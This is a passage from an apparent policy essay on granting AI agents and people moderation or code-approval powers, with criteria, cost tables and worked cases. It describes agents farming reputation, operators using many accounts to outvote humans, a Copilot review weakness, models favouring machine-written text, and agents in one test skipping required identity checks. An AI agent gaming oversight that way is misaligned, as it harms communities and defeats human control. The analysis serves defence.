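This protection disadvantages honest newcomers. A buyer with no history gets no ranking, and a provider stays unranked until somebody with a link to the buyer pays it. The tests considered only the 3,649 providers with at least two customers. A good new service with no customers could get onto people's lists by making the same payments as an attacker, but that is an odd thing to require of an honest service. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a list that somebody has vetted, which brings back the gatekeeper that open registries were meant to avoid.

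*Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposed a gentler approach for a marketplace where agents report how well other agents performed. New agents would appear in the rankings from the start, but their own reports would count for little at first, and the marketplace would audit between 1% and 5% of reports at random. The more false reports an operator files, the more likely the marketplace is to check one. At a 2% audit rate, an operator who files 100 has an 87% chance of having at least one checked. This deters the operator only if one bad report leads the marketplace to the operator's other accounts.

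### A small vote, many times over

Limiting a newcomer's influence works well as a defence against a single newcomer. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) builds this limit into a set of rules for agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge. Each new agent starts in the lowest of three tiers with a fixed minimum weight. Once it has enough accepted work and a good enough score, it moves up and can review others' submissions. Agents in the top tier can also challenge material that the group has already accepted.

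Johnson shows that the combined weight of m new accounts can be at most m times the minimum weight. This limits each account's weight, but the total still grows with every account the operator adds. Suppose ten trusted members each have a weight of 1 and all oppose a proposal. The table uses invented figures and assumes that an account costs $1.

| Weight of a new account | New accounts needed to outvote the ten | Cost | Honest newcomers needed to match one trusted member |
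|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 | $101 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 201 | $201 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 1,001 | $1,001 | 100 |

Cutting the weight to a tenth makes the attack about ten times as expensive, which is still cheap, and leaves honest newcomers with almost no say. In Johnson's system, new agents can't review anything until they move up a tier, so the operator would have to get them promoted first. Capable agents could earn promotion through good work, and they would then carry more weight. At 0.5 each, 21 of them would outvote the ten.

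A cap on the most trusted members has the same flaw, because an operator whose agent has reached the maximum can start another. Johnson acknowledges both problems and says the system would also need limits on creating identities, registration costs for operators and ways to detect coordinated behaviour.

Johnson's simulation doesn't show how well the rules would work against this attack, because the population stayed at 100 agents and nobody could add accounts. Under those conditions, the rules did fairly well. When only 25 of the agents were honest, 80.7% of the material the group accepted was good, compared with 74.0% under a simple majority vote. Hiding votes until voting closed helped more than any other single rule, because it stopped agents from copying respected members. Removing that rule lowered the share of good material by more than eight percentage points.

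Hidden votes would suit human communities too, since seeing the running total reassured at least one of Eostrix's supporters on Wikipedia. But hiding votes doesn't hinder an operator with 201 accounts, who can still tell all of them how to vote.

### Payments and praise

Anduin's protection depends on the attacker losing money to people outside the scheme, but liking or upvoting a post loses the attacker nothing. If a forum used the same calculation on upvotes, an agent could upvote everything you had upvoted, become one of your closest neighbours in the network and then recommend its operator's posts. The people whose posts it upvoted might even welcome the votes.

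A forum could charge for votes, but a fee high enough to deter a company would shut out most ordinary members. Friedman and Resnick warned of the same problem with entry fees. Helpful work is a forum's closest substitute for a fee, because other members keep the benefit, but agents have made that work easy to provide.

Some of the registry's lessons do apply to forums. A site can give more weight to feedback from members who took part in the exchange they are rating, such as the person who asked the question, and can confirm this from its own records instead of relying on the reviewer's word. This blocks the simplest fake ratings, though an operator's agents can still ask and answer one another's questions. A site can also show how many independent sources a score depends on, even when there are none. On Base, about nine in ten rated agents would have had none, if the flags are right.

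Personal rankings are harder for a forum to adopt. Two buyers can use different lists of providers without conflict, and a buyer who trusts the wrong people mostly harms itself. A forum can similarly personalize which posts each member sees. But it can't personalize bans, deletions or merges, because they apply to everyone, so members who trust different people still have to agree on who makes those decisions.

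## Criteria for who should hold oversight power

Communities have to agree on who may delete posts or ban people. The table compares eight ways of deciding whom to trust. Under failures, "false" means a record that didn't come from honest judgement, "hostile" means good work by someone who meant to abuse the power it earned, and "borrowed" means an agent's use of a person's standing.

| Community | What earns standing | What the standing proves | Who bears the penalty | Failures | Strength of the evidence |
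|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source code | Accepted changes, then a maintainer's invitation | Past changes were acceptable | The account | All three | Strong for XZ Utils, weaker for agents |
| Stack Overflow | Upvotes; for agents, reports on others' fixes | Readers liked the posts; an agent filed reports | The account, or the agent's owner | None clearly, though ChatGPT answers could earn points | Strong on the flood of AI answers, none on abused powers |
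| Reddit | Upvotes; for moderators, an invitation | Posts were popular | The account | False (bought votes) | Strong for the Zurich experiment, weak for the vote market |
| Wikipedia | Edits, a public vote, or approval of a bot's task | Activity, editors' good opinion, or a working program | The account | Probably hostile | A full public record of the vote, but private evidence against the candidate |
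| Webs of trust | Other members' certificates | Somebody was willing to vouch | Rarely the voucher | False (the fake Richard Stallman) | Strong for that account, thin on real attacks |
| Lobsters | One member's invitation | Somebody was willing to invite | The invitee, perhaps the inviter | None clearly | Weak, from a single incident |
| Community Notes | Ratings that match later verdicts; for agents, notes that people approve | Skill at predicting or winning approval | The account | None shown, though people coordinated ratings | Strong on AI-written notes, none on hidden AI raters |
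| Agent registries | Ratings from almost any account | Somebody paid a small fee | Almost nobody | False, very probably | Strong on the number of ratings, weaker on who owns the raters |

Community Notes and Stack Overflow's service for agents build a member's record mainly from judging other people's contributions. Elsewhere, members earn standing mostly by producing something or knowing someone, and the community takes that standing as a sign of how they will treat other people's work. The penalty for abuse usually falls on an account, which an operator with many agents can easily replace.

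The communities differ most in how many people a newcomer has to convince. One exhausted maintainer was enough at XZ Utils, and one member is enough at Lobsters, but a candidate for Wikipedia administrator needs broad support in a public vote. The communities also differ in what outsiders can see. Lobsters and the blockchains publish links between accounts, while Reddit and Wikipedia keep most of that information private.

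None of the eight cases involves an agent confirmed to have earned an oversight power through its own record and then abused it. The cases that involve agents mostly show that agents can earn standing or use someone else's. Any rule about giving agents oversight power is therefore partly a precaution.

### How little a clean record proves

As in the trial of a Wikipedia bot, any record of 300 actions without harm rules out a harm rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, *n* clean actions rule out rates above roughly 3/*n*. At a 1% rate, an account that went on to delete 10,000 posts would still delete 100 of them wrongly.

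This calculation works only if the account behaves the same way when the stakes rise, and Jia Tan's did not. The table shows how 1,000 hypothetical applicants would fare on a test that rejects anyone who causes harm even once. Ten of them are waiting to be promoted before they attack.

| Type of applicant | At the start | After 300 actions | After 3,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (harm in 0.1% of actions) | 900 | 667 | 45 |
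| Careless (harm in 2% of actions) | 90 | Almost none | None |
| Waiting to attack | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Attackers' share of those left | 1% | 1.5% | 18% |

The test screens out careless applicants very well, but making it longer removes careful people who eventually slip up, without removing any attackers.

Luck can also produce a clean record. If an operator runs 1,000 accounts that each guess the answers to ten yes-or-no checks, each account has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, so about one will. The operator can then put that account forward without disclosing the others.

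Twenty checks would stop pure guessing, since an operator would need about a million accounts to get one perfect score that way. But if the agents are right 90% of the time, about 122 of the 1,000 will pass all twenty. A perfect score is hard to interpret unless the community knows how many accounts the same operator entered.

### Six criteria and what supports them

A person or agent should hold an oversight power only if the arrangement meets six criteria. The evidence is much better for some criteria than for others.

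| Criterion | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The power is worth less than it costs to farm | Evidence on the price of accounts, but mostly guesses about what powers are worth |
| An identifiable person or body answers for the holder, and each operator gets one vote | Evidence that one party can pose as many, and argument for the remedy |
| The holder can lose something it cannot cheaply recreate | Argument from economic theory |
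| The holder is independent of those it judges, including by operator and underlying model | Evidence that models share a taste, and argument that this matters for moderation |
| The holder's record is in judging, not only in producing | Argument |
| The power is narrow, expires, and can be reversed | Argument, with support from the XZ attack and from rules that projects already use |

How strictly to apply these criteria depends on the power. A right to hide obvious spam for an hour needs much less protection than a right to appoint moderators.

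Communities can't easily make account farming expensive again, but they can pass the cost test by making the power less valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that farming a suitable account costs $200. A right to delete any post permanently might be worth $10,000 to a company with bad reviews, while a right to hide a post until a second person checks it might be worth $100. Only the weaker right passes the test, because it is worth less than the account costs to farm, and it might save volunteers nearly as much work as the stronger one.

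Whoever holds oversight power also needs something to lose by abusing it. If the holder is an agent, the loss has to fall on its operator. The simplest safeguard is a deposit. If moderators catch one abuse in five, a $500 deposit deters only abuse worth less than $100. A larger deposit would deter more, but would exclude people who can't afford it. A company's public reputation may be a better guarantee, provided that the company can't soon return under another name.

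### Someone to answer for each agent

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that tying agents to a responsible person or organisation is the only workable approach today, because an agent has no legal status. Open-source projects already face this problem. *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, which compares AI policies at six open-source organisations, notes that contributor agreements and review customs assume a legally accountable person.

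Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many computers, doesn't let contributors list an AI as co-author. Cosgrove explained in *Updates to the AI usage policy* (April 2026) that an AI cannot sign the project's contributor agreement. Another contributor, Brendan Burns, asked why the project accepted pull requests from Dependabot, an automated updater, but not from GitHub's Copilot. Speaking for himself, Benjamin Elder replied that the foundation in charge of the agreement wanted a human it could refer back to. He presumed that Dependabot was acceptable because its updates were purely mechanical.

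Several proposals would make it possible to check who operates an agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which identifies who is responsible for an agent, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary permission. In its example, Alice owns an agent and signs a credential that lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. *How to Count AIs* (2026) would put such limits in a public registry, so anyone dealing with an agent could check them. On a forum, an entry might record that an agent may hide posts in one section until 1 March.

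An agent may outlast the person who set it up. Under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent would need a clear owner to be registered, and an agent detached from its owner would lose its authority when its credential expired or it failed to check in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that agents should not be able to transfer their credentials, and that whoever deploys an agent should renew its credentials when the underlying model changes.

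The community's own software has to enforce these criteria. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a test in which agents were supposed to verify each other's identities but occasionally agreed to skip the check.

*Toward Web 4.0* also suggests defining an agent's uniqueness by its model, operator and declared capabilities. That may help tell agents apart, but it would be a poor basis for voting, because an operator could get three votes by running three models. *Delegation Rights* (2026) offers a better starting point by treating an agent as exercising its user's existing rights, so an owner with one vote and 200 agents would still have one vote. But even this is too permissive for oversight powers, because a community that made someone a moderator for their judgement hasn't agreed to let their agent moderate in their place.

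### Capping what one organisation can control

Limits on how much power one organisation can hold predate AI agents. *Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023) describes how the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, chooses the committee that nominates its leaders. The IETF draws the committee's ten voting members at random from a pool of eligible volunteers.

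Volunteers used to qualify mainly by attending three meetings in person, which took around five days per trip. Since the IETF began to count online attendance, a volunteer can qualify by logging in three times over at least eight months, potentially for free. Duke acknowledges that one person could now qualify under several names. The change made the IETF's test easier to pass, much as agents have made other tests easier to pass.

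With 300 honest volunteers and no other safeguard, an attacker would need 365 volunteers for a better-than-even chance of six seats. But the IETF allows at most two members from any organisation, so three organisations would have to conspire, and they would need 771 volunteers between them. According to Wodarek (2026), in *Risk of excessive DE-CIX influence on PeeringDB*, Kubernetes similarly limits each company to a third of the seats on its steering committee, which means two of the seven.

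These caps depend on knowing who works for whom. The IETF does not routinely verify volunteers' stated employers, but it publishes the list so that others can object. A forum that counted each operator once would have the same trouble with operators who hide behind friends or shell companies. The rule would still stop operators from openly being counted more than once, and it would give moderators a clear reason to act when they discovered an operator doing so in secret.

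### Models share a taste for machine-written text

A moderator shouldn't rule on posts by their own accounts, and the same applies to an operator's agents. Agents with different owners can also pose a problem if they run on the same model, and even agents on different models may judge more like one another than like people.

In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, five language models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, scientific paper or film, and saw each pair in both orders. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

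Żatuchin then tested whether each model preferred its own writing. After adjusting for how appealing each model's text was to every judge and how much each judge liked machine-written text in general, the remaining preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from −0.8 to 4.6, so the true figure could be zero. The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a preference of five points.

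If the same holds for moderation, an AI moderator might favour agents over people no matter which company built the agents. A forum therefore couldn't solve the problem by banning models made by the moderator's developer from posting.

Other studies have found that models somewhat favour their own answers or those of related models. Żatuchin summarises one in which judges favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that models scored their own answers higher than trusted reference judgements did, though larger models did this less. Some of the preference is deserved, as another study in Żatuchin's summary found that strong models favour their own answers to checkable questions largely because those answers are right.

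*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that in word-association tasks, models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, their makers and their makers' chief executives. This bias is a reason to be careful about letting a model moderate discussions of the company that built it.

None of this directly shows that an AI moderator would delete more human posts. The five models in Laurito's experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing a product description is different from enforcing a rule. Żatuchin also runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, although the data are public. A community could test its own candidate fairly easily by showing it human-written and machine-written posts that break the same rules and comparing how often it removes each kind.

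### Who may approve code now

Software projects have gone further than most communities in writing down what agents may decide. Apache Magpie is a framework for agents that help open-source maintainers. Its *Principles of agentic interaction for open-source maintainers* (2026) defines a maintainer as a human with write access or similar authority, and adds that "bots and agents do not" qualify. An agent may propose a merge, a label or a comment, but a maintainer has to confirm it, and blanket approval in advance doesn't count.

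The document says that a maintainer who isn't involved in each decision has handed their authority to a program, and gives the example of an agent that sorts 200 pull requests in ten minutes. But that pace leaves three seconds for each request. The rules also let a maintainer confirm a whole list with one keystroke if the agent has displayed every item, so a maintainer could follow the rules exactly and read almost nothing.

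Magpie allows one exception, which is off by default. Agents may merge certain routine changes themselves, such as formatting fixes and broken links, but never security changes. Before a project turns this on, it must have worked with human confirmation for at least two release cycles and found that the project was healthier as a result. A maintainer must also be able to undo each merge with one keystroke. This is close to what the six criteria would require. The riskiest of the permitted changes are updates to approved dependencies, the outside software that a project relies on, because the backdoored version of XZ Utils would have looked like a routine update.

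GitHub lets agents do more. Since 1 September, administrators have been able to count Copilot's approval towards the number of approvals a project requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is also off by default, and administrators can restrict it to particular files. An approval lapses if anyone changes the pull request afterwards.

When Copilot writes a pull request on GitHub, the person who asked for it may approve it, but that approval doesn't count towards the required number, so someone else has to check the code. This is a sensible rule, and projects that let Copilot approve code should extend it so that Copilot can't supply the required approval for its own work.

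A more serious problem for independence is that a contributor could change Copilot's reviewing instructions in the same pull request that Copilot is reviewing. GitHub explains that Copilot takes these instructions from the branch containing the proposed changes, which lets maintainers test new instructions before merging them. The problem matters much more once Copilot's approval counts. Administrators could reduce the risk by leaving the instruction files off the list of files Copilot may approve.

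InfoQ (2026) reports that Kubernetes requires human maintainers to retain final authority over every contribution. AI tools may comment. Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* describes one part of the project that labels pull requests when some of an AI reviewer's comments still need attention. Contributors must answer human reviewers without relying on AI.

Kubernetes' *AI Code Review Tools* sets out how a part of the project can adopt such a tool. Administrators first check what data and permissions it needs, then switch it on for 90 days in the parts of the project that asked for it. The people who requested it report on the quality of its reviews, and the administrators decide whether to keep it. Project leads can ask for its removal at any time. Of the three sets of rules, only this one sets a fixed trial period for the tool itself.

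The trial also gives the tool a record of judging, which is better evidence than a record of writing good code. A forum could similarly have a candidate mark posts for removal without actually removing them, then compare its choices with those of experienced moderators. Random checks should continue after the trial, as they should for an agent with bot approval on Wikipedia.

### Two hundred agents ask to delete posts

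Suppose a company runs 200 agents on a forum about solar panels. Each agent has written 300 well-received posts, and moderators have never had to remove any of those posts. The volunteer moderators are behind, so the company offers to help and asks for each agent to be allowed to delete posts.

The earlier example used an invented cost of $10 for an agent's account with voting rights. At that price, the company could have built all 200 accounts for $2,000. An installer with a page of angry reviews might pay more than that to get the reviews removed, so the request fails the cost test.

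The company has given its name and address, so somebody can answer for the agents. But it should count as one participant, so if the forum requires three moderators to agree on a deletion, the agents together can supply only one of those votes. The company may also have something to lose if it sells to the forum's members and values its reputation with them, but it has very little to lose if it exists only to run the agents.

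None of the agents' 60,000 posts is a decision about somebody else's post, so they are weak evidence of how well the agents would moderate. If all the agents run on the same model, the posts also aren't independent of one another. The agents would be judging posts that compete with their own for attention, and the company has asked for a right to delete anything, with no end date.

The forum should refuse, but it could make a smaller offer. After a trial in which its decisions weren't carried out, one agent could be allowed for 90 days to hide posts that link to known scam sites. It would have no power in discussions where the company's other agents had posted. Posters would get a reason and a way to appeal, any moderator could restore a post, and the permission would lapse if the company changed the model. This would let the company take over some of the dullest work if it only wanted to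 help, but it would gain almost nothing if it wanted to remove bad reviews.

### A volunteer of nine years

A volunteer has moderated the same forum under a pseudonym for nine years. The volunteer has deleted 3,000 posts, and other moderators have restored 60 of them.

The volunteer did far more work than power over a solar-panel forum would be worth to someone seeking only that, although someone else could buy or steal the finished account easily. The volunteer would lose years of standing and probably some friends if they abused the position. They also have a record of judging posts, with 2% of their decisions reversed. That rate is only a rough guide, because some authors who lost posts unfairly will have left without complaining.

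Other criteria are harder to meet. Perhaps nobody on the forum knows the volunteer's legal name. A lasting pseudonym that other moderators know well is probably enough for hiding and deleting ordinary posts, but it would be a weak basis for access to members' private data. After nine years, the volunteer also has friends and enemies on the forum, and should let someone else moderate their posts.

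Like many human moderators, the volunteer has broad power with no end date. Under the criteria, they could keep the job, but for a fixed term and with occasional checks on a sample of their decisions. If the volunteer began to let an agent choose which posts to delete, the nine-year record would provide little evidence about those choices, and the agent would need its own trial.

### Agents that judge better than tired people

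Agents may soon judge better than volunteers, if they don't already. They don't get bored, and they can read everything. *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation behind Kubernetes, points out that people's capacity to review code isn't growing with AI's output. Refusing to let agents decide anything could leave bad posts up and good pull requests unread.

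The criteria allow for this, because an agent that does well in a trial can hold a narrow power. But the best judge of a single case doesn't always make the whole system work best. Suppose a tired volunteer wrongly removes 8% of the harmless posts they check, and an agent wrongly removes 3%. Suppose also that every author appeals and different judges make unrelated mistakes.

| Who decides first | Who hears the appeal | Harmless posts that stay deleted |
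|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | Another volunteer | 0.64% |
| Agent | A copy of the same agent | Close to 3% |
| Agent | Volunteer | 0.24% |

A single agent judges better than a single volunteer, but two volunteers do better than two copies of the agent, because the copies tend to repeat each other's mistakes. Having the agent judge first and a person second works best. The advantage of this arrangement would be smaller in practice, because many authors don't appeal and a volunteer who sees the agent's verdict may simply agree with it.

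Better information can also help people without requiring them to give up any power. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) tested a standard file in which contributors and their agents set out the risks and evidence for a change. Reviewers identified the exact risk level in 37 of 38 cases with the file and 15 of 37 without it. Only 15 people took part, so the result is promising but tentative.

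### Credit for a long-lived agent

In the blog post *The Two-Class Problem of AI Contributors*, Kai (2026), an AI agent, argues for rewarding agents that stay around. The post distinguishes anonymous one-off contributions from those of agents that have a lasting identity, answer reviewers and come back. Kai, who had three pull requests merged into one project and one rejected by another, says maintainers should treat a returning agent's fourth pull request differently from a stranger's first, and agents should sign their work so that their records can follow them between projects.

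This is reasonable when a maintainer is deciding what to read first, but it is much too little for granting merge rights. Three successes rule out only failure rates above about 63%, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05, and the rejection weakens the evidence further.

Signing doesn't solve the main problem either. *Binding Agent ID* points out that a key doesn't guarantee that the program using it is still the same. The record should therefore belong to a specific combination of operator, model and instructions, and should count for less when any of them changes.

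Power over other people shouldn't be a reward for good work, whether a person or an agent did it. A community can reward a reliable contributor by thanking them, displaying their record or reviewing their next change sooner, without letting them delete anyone's posts.

### Rules that nobody can check

A site that reserves a power for people has to recognise them, and it often can't. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) summarises a study in which 4,600 participants could not detect self-descriptions written by a language model. In another, people chatting with both a person and a model picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Programs can also solve the picture puzzles that sites use to keep them out.

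Other obstacles may not last. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes how AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, uses its contributor agreement to detect humans. Signing requires logging in through a browser, which agents are currently bad at, partly because few maintainers want to give them that much access. A person can also sign and then leave everything else to an agent.

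A human-only rule still has some value. Honest operators will follow it, and moderators who discover a hidden agent can remove it without proving that it did harm. But the rule shouldn't be the only safeguard. Limits on oversight power, random checks and a way to reverse decisions work even if the community is wrong about who is making them.

### What a personhood credential can add

Personhood credentials, like those that Adler and colleagues proposed, could make a human-only rule easier to enforce. Porcelli's version relies on the digital identity wallets that European Union countries have to offer their residents. It works in three steps:

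1. A person's wallet shows their official identity data to an issuer.
2. The issuer gives the person a limited number of tokens, which it signs without seeing them, so that it can't recognise them later.
3. The person's browser spends a token at each site that asks for one. The site learns only that a trusted issuer signed it.

This would limit how many visitors one person could pretend to be, once the wallets limit each person to one pseudonym with the issuer. But Porcelli deliberately lets people have a program act within their quota, and says that a machine may still have produced a page that has a person behind it.

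The design also falls short for oversight powers, because the version Porcelli proposes for today's technology gives a site no lasting pseudonym to attach a record or a ban to. A more advanced version would give each person one pseudonym per site for a set period, but nobody can deploy it yet. Even then, the period would have to last at least as long as the oversight power.

Privacy is a serious objection to requiring credentials. World, one of the existing schemes, scans people's irises. In US states that require age checks, a single company serves more than 60% of the sites that verify ages, and it often asks for face photos and government ID. Porcelli's design keeps such details from the sites, but people must still trust the issuer, and anyone without a suitable wallet would need another way in. Requiring a credential from everyone who wants to comment would be excessive, but the requirement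 is easier to justify for the few people who can ban others.

People can also rent out their credentials. Porcelli notes that this happened with Idena, a system that verified people through tests they all took at the same time. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns of a market in which poor people sell their identities to AIs. If a credential cost $20 a month to rent, an operator could get twenty votes for $400, which is cheap if the votes are worth $10,000.

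A credential would still make the attack harder. The operator would have to rent a separate credential for each account from twenty different people, any of whom might reveal the scheme. A ban could also last, because a person who rented out their credential couldn't get a second one from the same issuer. Personhood credentials are therefore a useful addition to the other criteria but can't replace them.

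### Humans abuse trust too

Applying the criteria only to agents would be unfair and rather complacent. Jia Tan's attack on XZ Utils and the Eostrix candidacy on Wikipedia both happened before agents could do that kind of work. Human moderators also hold grudges and protect their friends.

The main difference between people and agents is scale, because an operator who finds a way to win promotion can repeat it with a hundred agents. Applying the same criteria to both will therefore usually give people more power than agents, even without a rule that presumes people are more honest.

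If a forum with twelve human moderators spent two hours a year reviewing each one, the reviews would take 24 hours of volunteers' time, and some moderators would resent them enough to leave. The forum could save time by renewing every moderator's term automatically unless enough members objected, but an operator with 200 accounts could produce as many objections as it liked. A quick check of a few randomly chosen decisions would be harder to manipulate.
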